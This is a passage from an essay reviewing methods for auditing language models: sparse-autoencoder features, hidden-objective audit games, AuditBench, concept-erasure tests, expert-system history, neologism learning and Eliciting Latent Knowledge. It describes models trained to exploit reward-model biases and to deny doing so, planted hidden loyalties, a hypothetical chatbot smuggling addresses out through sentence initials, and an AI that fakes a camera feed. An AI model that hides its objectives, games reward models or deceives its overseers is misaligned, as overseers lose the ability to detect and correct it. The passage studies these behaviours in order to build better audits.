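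The other main example comes from Anthropic. After a model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line, which ended in "rabbit". Experiments on the features confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme. Peng and colleagues cite no comparison with another method for this example.

The distinction makes sense because errors in a feature directly harm detection, whereas in discovery the next step can catch them. Suppose a feature responds to only 60% of headlines about protests. It would be a poor detector, but it could still lead a researcher to suspect that protests matter, and the researcher could then label every headline properly and check.

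The evidence for this distinction is limited. Peng and colleagues sorted results that other people had already published, so the distinction was bound to fit those results, and the same five researchers did the study of headlines. That study also had a measured outcome for every headline, whereas auditors looking for deception often have no measured outcomes.

Some results do not fit these categories well. Kantamneni and colleagues used features to discover problems in their datasets, a task where the concept is an output. In a collection of human and AI writing, they found through one feature that the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. But they also discovered this with an ordinary probe, by looking at which tokens in other texts activated it most. The problem that interests Marks fits neither category, because the concept is known but the labels are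 missing.

The 2026 conference version, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* by Peng, Movva and colleagues, is more cautious. It says only that autoencoders "may be less effective" for known concepts, and its title no longer advises against using them there. The claim about unknown concepts remains, and audits with a hidden answer are a good way to test it.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

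In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The aim was to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that imitate human judges by scoring a language model's answers during training. The researchers wrote fictional documents claiming that reward models have 52 biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Once the model had learned about these biases, they trained it to exploit 47 of them.

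The model also began to exploit the other five, as well as new biases it read about in a prompt. The researchers concluded that it had acquired a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. They also trained it not to admit this.

Three teams received the model and its training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not discover it. The successful teams all found the small set of documents about the biases. Their methods included looking for features that were highly active on suspicious documents and pressing the model for information.

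The fastest team used an autoencoder. Marks and colleagues later showed that the team could instead have used ordinary semantic search, which converts a query and each document into vectors and returns the documents closest to the query. They also found other uses of autoencoders that did better than this search, but by then they knew what they were looking for.

Features therefore helped the fastest team find the evidence quickly, but there were other ways to find it. Four teams of different sizes and backgrounds are too few to rank the methods, and the fourth team lacked both the training data and access to the model's internals, so its failure does not show which of them mattered. Reading the training data was also unusually useful here because the documents stated the biases outright. If a model had learned the same habit from thousands of slightly skewed scores, there would have been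 no such documents to find.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent instead of human teams so that they could repeat the audit thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Half learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it and half from fictional documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a stronger method for half of them.

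The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, had no access to the training data. It could chat with the model and use one additional tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
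| Many prompts that supply the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor from 2025 | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful tools, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Petri did worse overall, but it was better at exposing models that deferred to users, which it did in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for ordinary chat. It did worse on models with a hidden concern for animal welfare.

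Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. The five tools that used the models' internals helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, where they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. Giving the model many passages to continue raised it to 86.6%.

This result counts against the claim that features are good at revealing unknown concepts, but the test put them at a disadvantage. The autoencoder tool showed the agent features from 50 general prompts, and a feature for loyalty to a country may well be inactive when the conversation isn't about politics. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools that gave useful evidence when tested separately often failed to help the agent, because it used them too little, could not separate the evidence from the noise, or did not turn the evidence into a guess. A stronger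 agent might make better use of the same features.

### Looking for what other models lack

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, try to reduce the noise by removing what a model shares with others. They train one sparse dictionary on four models together and label its features once. For a new model, they rebuild its activations as well as they can from those shared features, then train a second autoencoder on the remainder. If the activation is (3, 4) and the shared features can rebuild only (3, 1), the second autoencoder receives (0, 3).

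Wu and Che planted three objectives in each of two models. The objectives were to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defend Ptolemy's astronomy and promote the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked features by how much more active they were on transcripts that showed the objective than on ordinary ones. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. On one of the models, Mistral, they also tried an ordinary autoencoder and a crosscoder trained on a pair of models. The best relevant feature ranked 12th for the autoencoder and 9th for the crosscoder. Suppressing the top six features from the remainder stopped the planted behaviour in both models.

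Removing the shared features evidently helped, but an auditor who read the top 20 features would have found the objective with any of the three methods. More importantly, the ranking depended on prompts that Wu and Che built around each objective. An auditor who didn't already suspect the model of advertising desserts would not have had those prompts.

Wu and Che also examined the other model, Qwen 2.5, without planting anything. On political prompts, the remainder contained features for emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting public order ahead of individual rights. Suppressing these features reduced the share of answers framed around law and order from 100% to 42% on the prompts tested, while answers to 100 unrelated prompts hardly changed. This is closer to real discovery, although they had chosen politics as the topic. The method would miss a fault common to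 all the reference models, because it would end up among the shared features and look normal.

### Concepts that an edit was meant to erase

Developers sometimes edit an image generator so that it will no longer draw something, such as nudity or a copyrighted character. They usually check the edit by looking at the pictures the model produces. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder to test whether the edited model could still be made to draw the erased subject.

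To test whether the edit had erased the concept of a cat, the researchers gave the original and edited models pairs of prompts that differed only in asking for a cat or a dog. They selected features that responded to "cat" in the original model but responded less after the edit. For those features, they calculated the original model's average difference between the cat and dog prompts, then added it to the edited model's activations while it generated new scenes.

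Across 13 concepts and six ways of erasing them, objects and nudity came back most often. An automatic detector found bicycles in 81 to 100% of the images for the five methods tested, and nudity in 48 to 77%. Monet's style never returned. Adding the same values to random features usually had little or no effect. These rates are somewhat inflated, because for each case the team reported whichever of two ways of choosing layers gave the better test results. Some images contained only parts or textures of the erased object.

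The audit therefore revealed something that ordinary pictures had not, but it is unclear how much of the concept remained in the edited model. Shi and colleagues point out that the edited model may have drawn a cat from information they supplied from the original model. Their main comparison was with random features, so it doesn't show whether a simple difference between average activations would have worked as well. The audit again tested for a known concept, since somebody had to name "cat" before it began.

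### Planted flaws already have names

Researchers who test auditors with a planted flaw need a known answer to grade against. In AuditBench, a language model compared the agent's guesses with a written description of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues graded their teams on whether they identified the objective and the list of biases. The auditors did not know the answer, but the researchers had to be able to write it down, so these tests cannot include a flaw that nobody has a concept for.

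Tests with planted flaws probably favour questioning over features. A language model writing audit prompts is likely to try familiar faults, such as flattery and political bias, and researchers tend to plant much the same ones. Features might have a greater advantage on a flaw that the model would not test for and researchers would not think to plant, but no planted test has measured this.

Discoveries in models that nobody has tampered with avoid the problem. The two competing mechanisms behind Claude Opus 4.6's false report are one example, and Qwen's political features may be another. But without a list of those models' flaws, nobody can calculate what share of the flaws a method found.

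Researchers could instead grade auditors on their predictions. They could train a model to fail on inputs selected by a complicated formula, then ask auditors which new inputs will make it fail. Researchers could score the answers without having a word for the flaw. However, an auditor could do well by using a probe trained on past failures and still not know what those inputs had in common.

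## Naming a machine's concepts and teaching them to people

Auditors who can predict a model's failures but can't say what those failures have in common may need a concept that people don't yet have. One way to get it is to have a machine produce a grouping, which people then name, test and learn to use. Researchers tried this on chess endgames in the 1980s and have since tried it on the chess program AlphaZero and on language models. Naming a machine's concept turned out to be easy, but it is much harder to tell whether the person who names it has understood it.

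### Making induced rules readable

The decision trees that ID3 produced were often accurate but impossible to follow. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, thought this could be dangerous, and gave the example of the Hoogovens steel mill, where productivity dropped abruptly in 1975, soon after engineers installed a highly automated control system. The operators did not fully understand the system, so they intervened late, only when something was clearly going wrong. The mill did worse than mills with traditional controls.

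Shapiro's remedy, developed with Tim Niblett, was structured induction:

1. An expert breaks the problem into smaller questions, and breaks those down again until a programmer can write a test for each of the smallest.
2. Starting at the bottom, the expert supplies examples for one question at a time, and ID3 derives a short rule that answers it.
3. The expert checks the rule and names it. It then serves as a ready-made attribute for the question above.

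The harder of Shapiro's two trials was an endgame in which White has a king and a pawn one step from promotion, Black has a king and a rook, and it is White's turn. The program had to determine whether White could win from each of 209,718 legal positions. Shapiro knew of no written rules for this. The finished solution divided the problem into nine linked questions, one of which was whether Black could delay the pawn by threatening a double attack.

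ID3 needed 61 examples to produce a perfect set of rules with this hierarchy and 175 without it. When Shapiro gave ID3 the same 61 examples but no hierarchy, its trees classified 72% of positions correctly on average, compared with 62% for calling every position a win. Shapiro estimated that the hierarchy supplied 84% of the solution's power to classify positions, so most of the knowledge in the algorithm's rules came from how people had divided up the problem.

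The structured program could also print each question it evaluated about a position, along with the answer. Before Shapiro had a complete database to check it against, the program was wrong on 15 positions. The printed commentary helped to correct all 15 in under two hours, whereas similar errors had earlier taken about 20 times as long. An unstructured tree needed only about 15% less computation to run.

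The commentary also exposed a fault that no accuracy score could have revealed. In two positions where White was already checkmated, the program correctly classified White as unable to win, but it did so through tests for other things, without testing for checkmate. Shapiro insisted that the program should classify positions for the right reasons, because otherwise its explanations would mislead people.

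The evidence that people could learn from these rules is thinner. Shapiro concluded that a person can follow a rule if it is a single line of no more than about seven tests. He turned the commentary into a manual and thought it could plainly help with training, but he did not try it on students. The best evidence is Shapiro himself, who knew nothing about the endgame at the start and could later discuss it on equal terms with Danny Kopec, a US National Master. But someone who spends weeks building a program will learn a good deal about its subject however readable the rules are.

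### A program that asked for names

In structured induction, people still had to think of every intermediate concept. Stephen Muggleton, another Edinburgh student, had already worked on software that combined induction with automatic explanations. Muggleton (1986) reports in *Inductive Acquisition of Expert Knowledge* that industry used a commercial version to build two large expert systems. His next programs, Duce and CIGOL ("logic" spelled backwards), invented intermediate concepts and prompted the user to name them.

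Michie and Hayes-Michie explain how both worked. Duce starts from examples written as if-then rules and looks for ways to rewrite them with fewer terms. Two tasks for a robot that moves blocks might have these conditions:

- **Task 1:** B is on A, C is on B, get B.
- **Task 2:** B is on A, C is on B, get A.

Duce finds the pair of conditions that the tasks share and prompts the user to name it. The user answers "stack", and each task now needs only "stack" and one other condition. Defining "stack" adds three terms (the name and its two conditions) and each use saves one, so the new word saves space only if at least four tasks use it. Saving space is a reasonable test of whether a concept deserves a name, but a grouping can shorten a set of rules without making sense to a person. Duce therefore also lets the user reject the grouping.

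CIGOL could invent relations between things, which Duce could not. In a session from 1988, it had to learn which positions of a white king, a white rook and a black king are illegal when it is White's turn. A position is illegal if two pieces share a square, the kings are next to each other, or the black king is in check. CIGOL received only the squares the pieces stood on, with no attributes such as "next to". The user gave it two illegal positions:

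| White king | White rook | Black king |
|---|---|---|
| c4 | h1 | d5 |
| c5 | h1 | d6 |

CIGOL first proposed that a position is always illegal if the rook is on h1, the white king is anywhere on the c-file and the black king is anywhere on the d-file. The user rejected this. With the kings on c1 and d8, for example, the position is legal.

CIGOL then proposed that such a position is illegal if the ranks (rows) of the two kings are related by p39, a relation that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6. It prompted the user with "What shall I call p39?", and the user typed "adjacent".

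That name covers more than the program had found, because p39 consisted of only two pairs of numbers. Michie and Hayes-Michie remark that somebody in another field might have called the same relation "successor", which also fits both pairs. If the kings stand on c5 and d4, only "adjacent" applies, since 4 is next to 5 but does not come after it. The user did not need to try this position, because they knew the rules of chess and recognised part of them. Somebody without the concept could not have told from two examples which word was right.

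The user also kept the program from learning incorrect rules. Muggleton's group built versions of Duce and CIGOL that accepted every proposal automatically, which usually led to incorrect generalisations. In the session above, automatic acceptance would have added the first proposal, which is wrong for 36 of the 64 positions it covers. Michie and Hayes-Michie say that the interactive version never adds an incorrect rule, but only because they define the user's answers as correct. An auditor asked to approve a proposed concept for a model's behaviour may lack the knowledge to judge it.

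### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

CIGOL rediscovered a concept that every chess player knows. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so researchers could search it for concepts that even the best players lack.

Some evidence suggests that strong chess networks depart from human concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to 50–65%. The deeper layers may use unfamiliar concepts, or they may hold the familiar ones in a form that the researchers' methods could not detect.

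In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that separate the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They treated each direction as a candidate concept and applied two filters to it.

The team first tested whether another machine could learn each concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the wrong moves in positions illustrating the concept, and trained it on some of those positions. If it then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind, the concept counted as teachable. The team then filtered for novelty, keeping a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's own games reconstructed its direction better than activations from human games did.

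Neither the two filters nor the lessons required anyone to put the concept into words. Four grandmasters who had all won world championship titles first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

This worked much better than asking chess experts to describe a computed win of queen against two bishops, perhaps because the grandmasters had to find moves rather than explain them. It is also the closest anyone has come to showing that people can learn a concept taken from inside a machine.

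But four people each solved a small number of positions, so one or two lucky answers could change a score noticeably. There was no control group that practised for the same time without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from warming up or from easier positions. The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as to take strange moves seriously, which would help in any positions chosen because AlphaZero's play was unusual. The novelty filter does not rule this out, because it shows that a direction is poorly represented in human games, not that the players learned it.

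### New words for machine concepts

People usually name an extracted feature with words they already have. Discover-then-Name concept bottleneck models automate this for images. A sparse autoencoder extracts features from CLIP, a network that represents pictures and words as vectors in the same space. The method compares each feature with a list of words and gives it the one whose vector points in the most similar direction. A simple classifier then uses the named features to predict what an image shows. Unlike the designers of the x-ray model, people using this method don't have to choose concepts for each new task. But the closest word may be a poor fit, as "adjacent" would have been if p39 had meant "successor".

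Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for machines' concepts. They argue that familiar words encourage researchers to see human concepts in machines. For example, a neuron found by OpenAI researchers became known as the "sentiment neuron" because its activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A new word would remind people that what the neuron responds to probably differs from sentiment in ways they have yet to discover.

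One objection is that people could describe any machine concept in ordinary language. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but think it would be too cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to explain the idea every time, and they could not form "houseboat". Another objection is that machine and human concepts will converge as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that a superhuman machine is likely to have more concepts that people lack. They cite the 37th move by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised top players.

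Giving a model a new word means more than typing it into a prompt. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a study in which replacing a single word with a newly coined near-synonym almost halved the quality of machine translation on average. Hewitt and colleagues therefore train the word:

1. They add a word to the model's vocabulary and give it an embedding, the vector that represents a word when it enters the model.
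2. They put the word into ordinary instructions, such as "Give me a ___ answer", and pair each instruction with one answer that shows the concept and another that does not.
3. They adjust the embedding until it makes the first kind of answer more likely and the second less likely. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

Most of the experiments taught human concepts to a version of Gemma. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always gave 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right answer, compared with 69% for ten random guesses. A word trained to mean "different from before" made the guesses much more varied.

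In an experiment that went in the other direction, researchers had Gemma score its own answers out of 5, then trained a new word on the contrast between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" this word, Gemma gave an effusive one, but when asked for one that was "extremely not" this word, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. This shows that Gemma rates refusals poorly, though the average scores for the two kinds of answer differed only modestly, at 3.8 and 3.2. Comparing the new word with "good" would show whether it means anything that "good" does not.

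### Asking the model what its word means

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tried to find out what such words mean by asking the model. They trained new words for seven simple concepts in a small version of Gemma, then asked it for synonyms and for longer descriptions, which a stronger model condensed into a single instruction. To test a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way.

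The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples each method closed. A figure above 100% means the answers went further than the examples.

| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
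| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions usually worked well, which is surprising because Gemma had only seen the new words next to examples. With "like", however, the trained word reliably produced the habit but the description mostly did not.

Some of the synonyms made no sense to people. For the word that produced single-sentence answers, Gemma suggested "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. It passes their test because the test measures a phrase's effect on a model, which does not show that a person reading the phrase will understand the concept.

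A description can also succeed by producing something other than the original concept. The description for wrong answers instructed the model to reply with a randomly chosen word or a string of random characters, or to be unhelpful and brief. Such replies are wrong, but so is answering "Lyon" when asked for the capital of France, and the score of 127% counts both kinds of answer as successes. An auditor who wanted to study confident errors would learn little from random characters.

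The follow-up also included a concept with no everyday name: answers that are more probable under a stronger Gemini model than Gemma's usual answers are. After training, requests that used the new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers put five examples in the prompt instead. People can use the word to get these answers without knowing what makes them more probable, so being able to use it isn't enough for an audit.

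### Testing people where two concepts differ

To show that a person has learned a machine's concept, and not a familiar one close to it, a test has to include cases where the two give different answers. Suppose auditors find a feature in a chatbot that is active when a reply praises somebody's work without mentioning anything specific. The strongest examples happen to be replies to weak essays, so an auditor calls the feature "flattery", meaning undeserved praise. The feature and the word agree on some replies and disagree on others:

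| Reply | Is the feature active? | Is it flattery? |
|---|---|---|
| "Wonderful work!" (weak essay) | yes | yes |
| "Your second paragraph contradicts your first." (weak essay) | no | no |
| "Wonderful work!" (excellent essay) | yes | no |
| "Your argument about tariffs is flawless." (weak essay) | no | yes |

Suppose two auditors study some examples and then predict whether the feature will be active on 100 new replies. Ninety are like those in the first two rows, and ten are like those in the last two. One auditor has learned only "flattery", and gets the 90 right and the ten wrong. The other has learned the feature but makes a mistake one time in ten, and gets 81 of the 90 and nine of the ten right. Both score 90% overall, but on the ten replies where flattery and the feature differ, the first scores 0% and the second 90%. Someone guessing at random would have about a 1% chance of getting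 nine or more of those ten right.

This test has an answer key, unlike a test of whether a reply is deceptive, because auditors can look up whether the feature was active. They could find replies where the concepts differ by training a probe on people's labels for flattery and searching for texts where the probe and the feature give different results. People would then have to check those texts, since the probe may have made a mistake. The auditors who take the test should not have seen these texts during their training.

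Testing other groups on the same replies would help. If people who have heard only the word "flattery" do as well as those who studied the examples, the lesson taught the second group nothing new. A group that practised without feedback would show how much improvement comes from practice alone.

A similar test for the grandmasters would use pairs of positions that look alike. In one, AlphaZero's concept would favour a surprising move, and in the other, a small change would make the ordinary move best. A player who had learned only to look for surprising moves would do well on the first and badly on the second. Schut and colleagues could choose the pairs by checking how strongly each position activates the concept's direction.

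Shared mistakes are also useful evidence. One misleading picture fooled all five professional chick sexers, which suggests that they relied on the shape of the bead. Similarly, auditors who have learned a model's concept should expect the feature to be active where the human word would be wrong.

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because a person might have learned a third concept that matches the feature on every reply in the test. Auditors can reduce this risk by listing several familiar concepts that could be confused with the feature and including cases that separate it from each. They can also ask people to predict how the chatbot's replies will change when the feature is strengthened, then strengthen it and check the predictions. If a thorough search finds almost no texts where the feature and "flattery" differ, auditors can keep using the old word for conversations of that kind,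 but they would need to search again before using it for others.

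## How far the lesson of expert systems carries over

Someone who thinks auditors should begin with a model's own features can build an argument on the record of expert systems:

1. The concepts and rules that experts stated left out much of what guided their decisions.
2. An audit limited to concepts that people can state will have similar gaps.
3. A model may use concepts that people lack.
4. Extracted features can reveal what a list of stated concepts leaves out.
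5. Therefore, auditors should start from the model's features.

### Did elicitation sink expert systems?

The best evidence that experts' rules fell short comes from direct comparisons such as the soybean study, though the engineers' weighting and errors in the data may explain part of the shortfall. Clancey denied that experts had rules stored in their minds that their stated rules could fail to match. Even if he was right, asking experts for rules could still be a poor way to reproduce their decisions.

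The industry's failure to grow as forecast might seem to be further evidence. Gaines reprints a 1985 projection that the AI market would reach $4.2 billion in 1990, including $810 million for expert systems. According to Grandon Gill, who studied what became of early commercial systems, the market turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller than predicted.

The Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) is the transcript of a session that year in which some of the industry's founders discussed its decline. Feigenbaum recalled asking the head of Fujitsu's laboratories in 1987 what message to take back to the United States, and being told, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Others blamed poor managers, or tools so complicated that customers turned off most of the features. Paul Harmon, who had covered the industry for a newsletter, thought there had never been enough demand, but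 several founders flatly disagreed.

Feigenbaum also mentioned the cost of maintenance. The computer maker DEC spent $2.7 million a year updating the program that configured its machines, because its products kept changing. But *Expert systems in UK business* describes upkeep as "far less onerous" than for large programs in COBOL, the standard business language. Typical British projects took three months to two years of one person's work, so the resulting systems were probably much easier to maintain than DEC's program.

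The programs also often failed on unusual cases without giving any warning. Keravnou and Washbrook (1989), in *What is a deep expert system?*, imagine a program that manages a patient's breast cancer. If the patient also develops lung cancer, the program may not detect that the case has moved beyond its expertise.

Ordinary databases were a simpler alternative. *Knowledge Acquisition*, which mainly blames the bottleneck, adds that tables of facts were far easier to build and maintain than systems that reason. Database companies also had a common language, SQL, while makers of expert-system tools had none. Feigenbaum remembered engineers from the database company Oracle attending one of his tutorials in the 1980s and deciding by the afternoon coffee break that they could put the technology into their own product.

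Gill's survey is more systematic than these recollections. He traced systems listed in a 1987 catalogue and found that by 1992 most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were thriving. The main causes of failure appeared to be managerial, such as users not accepting a system or its developers leaving, rather than missed technical or economic goals. But a catalogue of commercial applications would omit projects that collapsed because nobody could get the knowledge out of the expert. Gill's results therefore suggest that most of the finished systems that failed did so for reasons other than difficulty eliciting knowledge, but they can't show how many systems were never finished because of it.

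The causes of the decline of expert systems also overlap. When DEC changed a product, somebody had to obtain the new knowledge and put it into rules, so part of the cost of maintenance came from further elicitation. The systems failed on unusual cases partly because nobody had supplied the knowledge they needed. Elicitation was probably one of several causes of the decline, and the decline adds little to what the direct comparisons show.

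Some systems built from knowledge elicited from experts worked well. Gaines cites one that monitored fermentation tanks at the drug company Eli Lilly. Within weeks, the expert was satisfied that it reached the same conclusions he would have reached from the data. It saved him 40 hours a month and paged him or an assistant when its conclusion was uncertain.

### Norms and skills

Expert-system companies later found a market in "business rules", software that applies an organisation's procedures. At the Computer History Museum meeting, Harmon said this kind of knowledge was very easy to capture, because the procedures were already in a rulebook and nobody had to get rules of thumb from an expert.

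A strong objection to comparing auditors with knowledge engineers is that an expert system had to reproduce a skill, while an auditor only has to detect a violation. A football referee, for example, can spot a handball without being able to play as well as the striker.

People also decide what counts as honest, whereas they do not decide which disease a soybean plant has. A pathologist can therefore learn from rules derived from cases that a diagnosis was wrong, but people cannot learn from a model's activations whether a white lie is acceptable. If a model had one feature for white lies and jokes, auditors would learn something about the model but have no reason to change the norm.

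However, a clear norm does not tell auditors all the ways a model might break it. Suppose a company forbids its chatbot to pass customers' addresses to advertisers. An auditor tests for messages that contain addresses, but the chatbot spells out a postcode with the first letters of its sentences. Anyone who noticed this would call it a violation, but the auditor did not test for it. Looking at the model's features might help auditors find such methods.

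Written norms are not always simple to apply either. Gaines mentions an early attempt to encode an oil company's procedure manual, in which rules with exceptions proved the most natural format. If a norm depends on a word such as "misleading", auditors may also be unable to explain fully how they recognise a violation. The record of expert systems therefore applies to auditors' ability to recognise and anticipate violations, but much less to their authority to decide what counts as one.

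### Do models share people's concepts?

A list of human concepts would miss less if models came to use the same concepts. Huh and colleagues gave some reason to expect this in 2024, when they proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

To test this, researchers give two models the same items, such as 1,000 pictures for one and their captions for the other. For each item, they find the ten others that each model places closest to it. If the two lists of ten share three items on average, the score is 0.3. Unrelated models would score about 10/999, or 0.01.

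Other measures compare the overall layout of the items, including the distances between them. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that scores on these measures can rise with a model's size even when two models have nothing in common. Longer activation vectors produce more similarity by chance, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. They corrected for this by shuffling which items corresponded and measuring how high the scores went by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall layout disappeared. The models still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were.

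*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of links (999 links for 1,000 items) and counted how many links two models shared. More capable models generally shared more links, but this trend weakened when the links also had to be similar in length.

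These results are of limited help to auditors. Two models might both place "fib" next to "white lie" but differ in how close they place either to "fraud", and that difference could change which statements a probe flags. The studies also compare models with one another, and all the models could share a concept that no person has.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares models with people more directly. More than 40 models grouped 1,049 items into categories that matched human ones better than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, BERT-large scored 0.60, at least as high as some models 100 times its size. The models did much worse at matching people's judgements of how typical an item is of its category, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. For most models, the correlation with these judgements was below 0.2. A model's concept may therefore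 cover roughly the same cases as the human one but differ in which cases are most typical.

Some evidence also counts against convergence. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites findings that networks trained from different random seeds have measurably different representations. Hewitt and colleagues point out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's answer, and they expect people to remain unable to reason about such effects. This shows that people do not fully understand the model, but the answer could change because of a quirk in the model's computation rather than an unfamiliar concept.

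AlphaZero is better evidence, since strong players improved after studying moves that illustrated its unfamiliar concepts. It is therefore safe to say that a model *may* use concepts people lack. Such concepts are probably more common where models outperform people than in everyday classification. It is less clear how often they matter to violations an auditor would care about.

### When a model describes the world differently

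In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider what happens when a model's concepts do not match people's. They call this an ontology mismatch. An ontology here is the set of things and properties someone uses to describe the world.

The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is an AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and chooses the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. In some sequences, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond. The AI would probably have to represent the theft to predict this video correctly, but people watching the video would see nothing wrong.

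People could train a small additional network, called a reporter, to answer questions using the AI's internal activity. They would train it on cases they understand well enough to label. The reporter might learn to translate what the AI represents into human terms, or it might learn to predict what a person would believe after watching the video. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the two kinds of reporter would answer as follows:

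| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and the camera works | Yes | Yes |
| The camera shows a thief taking the diamond | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and fakes the picture | No | Yes |

People can reliably label only the first two cases, in which both reporters give the right answer, so training could produce either reporter. The same risk applies to a deception probe. If its training labels cover only lies that people noticed, it may learn to detect what people would notice.

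An ontology mismatch makes the direct translator harder to obtain. If the AI represents what is at each position in the room, the translator only has to find the diamond's position. If the AI represents only atoms, the translator must also identify which atoms make up the diamond. Christiano and colleagues think such a neat difference is unlikely. They worry more about messy mismatches, in which the AI's internal structures are ones a person would not recognise as abstractions.

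One proposal is to penalise complicated reporters, since a human simulator needs an entire model of how people reason. But the translator grows more complicated as the AI does, while the simulator need not, so the penalty could eventually favour the simulator. Another proposal is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses that state as a source of random numbers to choose among explanations a person would find plausible.

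These thought experiments describe the worst case, so they do not show that current probes behave this way. They give auditors a reason to look beyond human labels, but auditors would still have to translate the features they extract, because the question of whether the diamond is safe is in human terms. An auditor with a million features from a messy model would have to work out which ones indicate the answer.

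### Extraction without an oracle

Rule induction could rely on an oracle, a source of answers taken as correct. Pathologists had diagnosed the soybean plants, and Thompson's database gave the result of every position in its chess endgame. Many builders had something weaker, since an expert's judgement was often the only available "gold standard", as Slatter points out in *Cognitive Emulation in Expert System Design*. Still, even a fallible expert could judge whether a program had diagnosed a case correctly. By contrast, nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with the ones an autoencoder finds.

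Researchers have tried to get around this by making artificial activations from features they choose themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 features, some common and others rare, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth, the top-k type, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

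When every feature was equally common, the top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three still found almost none. So extraction can work very well under favourable conditions, but accurate reconstruction does not show that it has worked. Artificial features with random directions may be easier or harder to find than those in a real model.

The team then compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random ones on real language models:

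| Test | Ordinary | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How well labels predict a feature's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one attribute without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random autoencoders were less random than they sound. In one version, each feature's direction could move during training as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. The direction could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The results therefore show that these tests are poor at distinguishing a good set of features from a rough one, not that learned features are meaningless.

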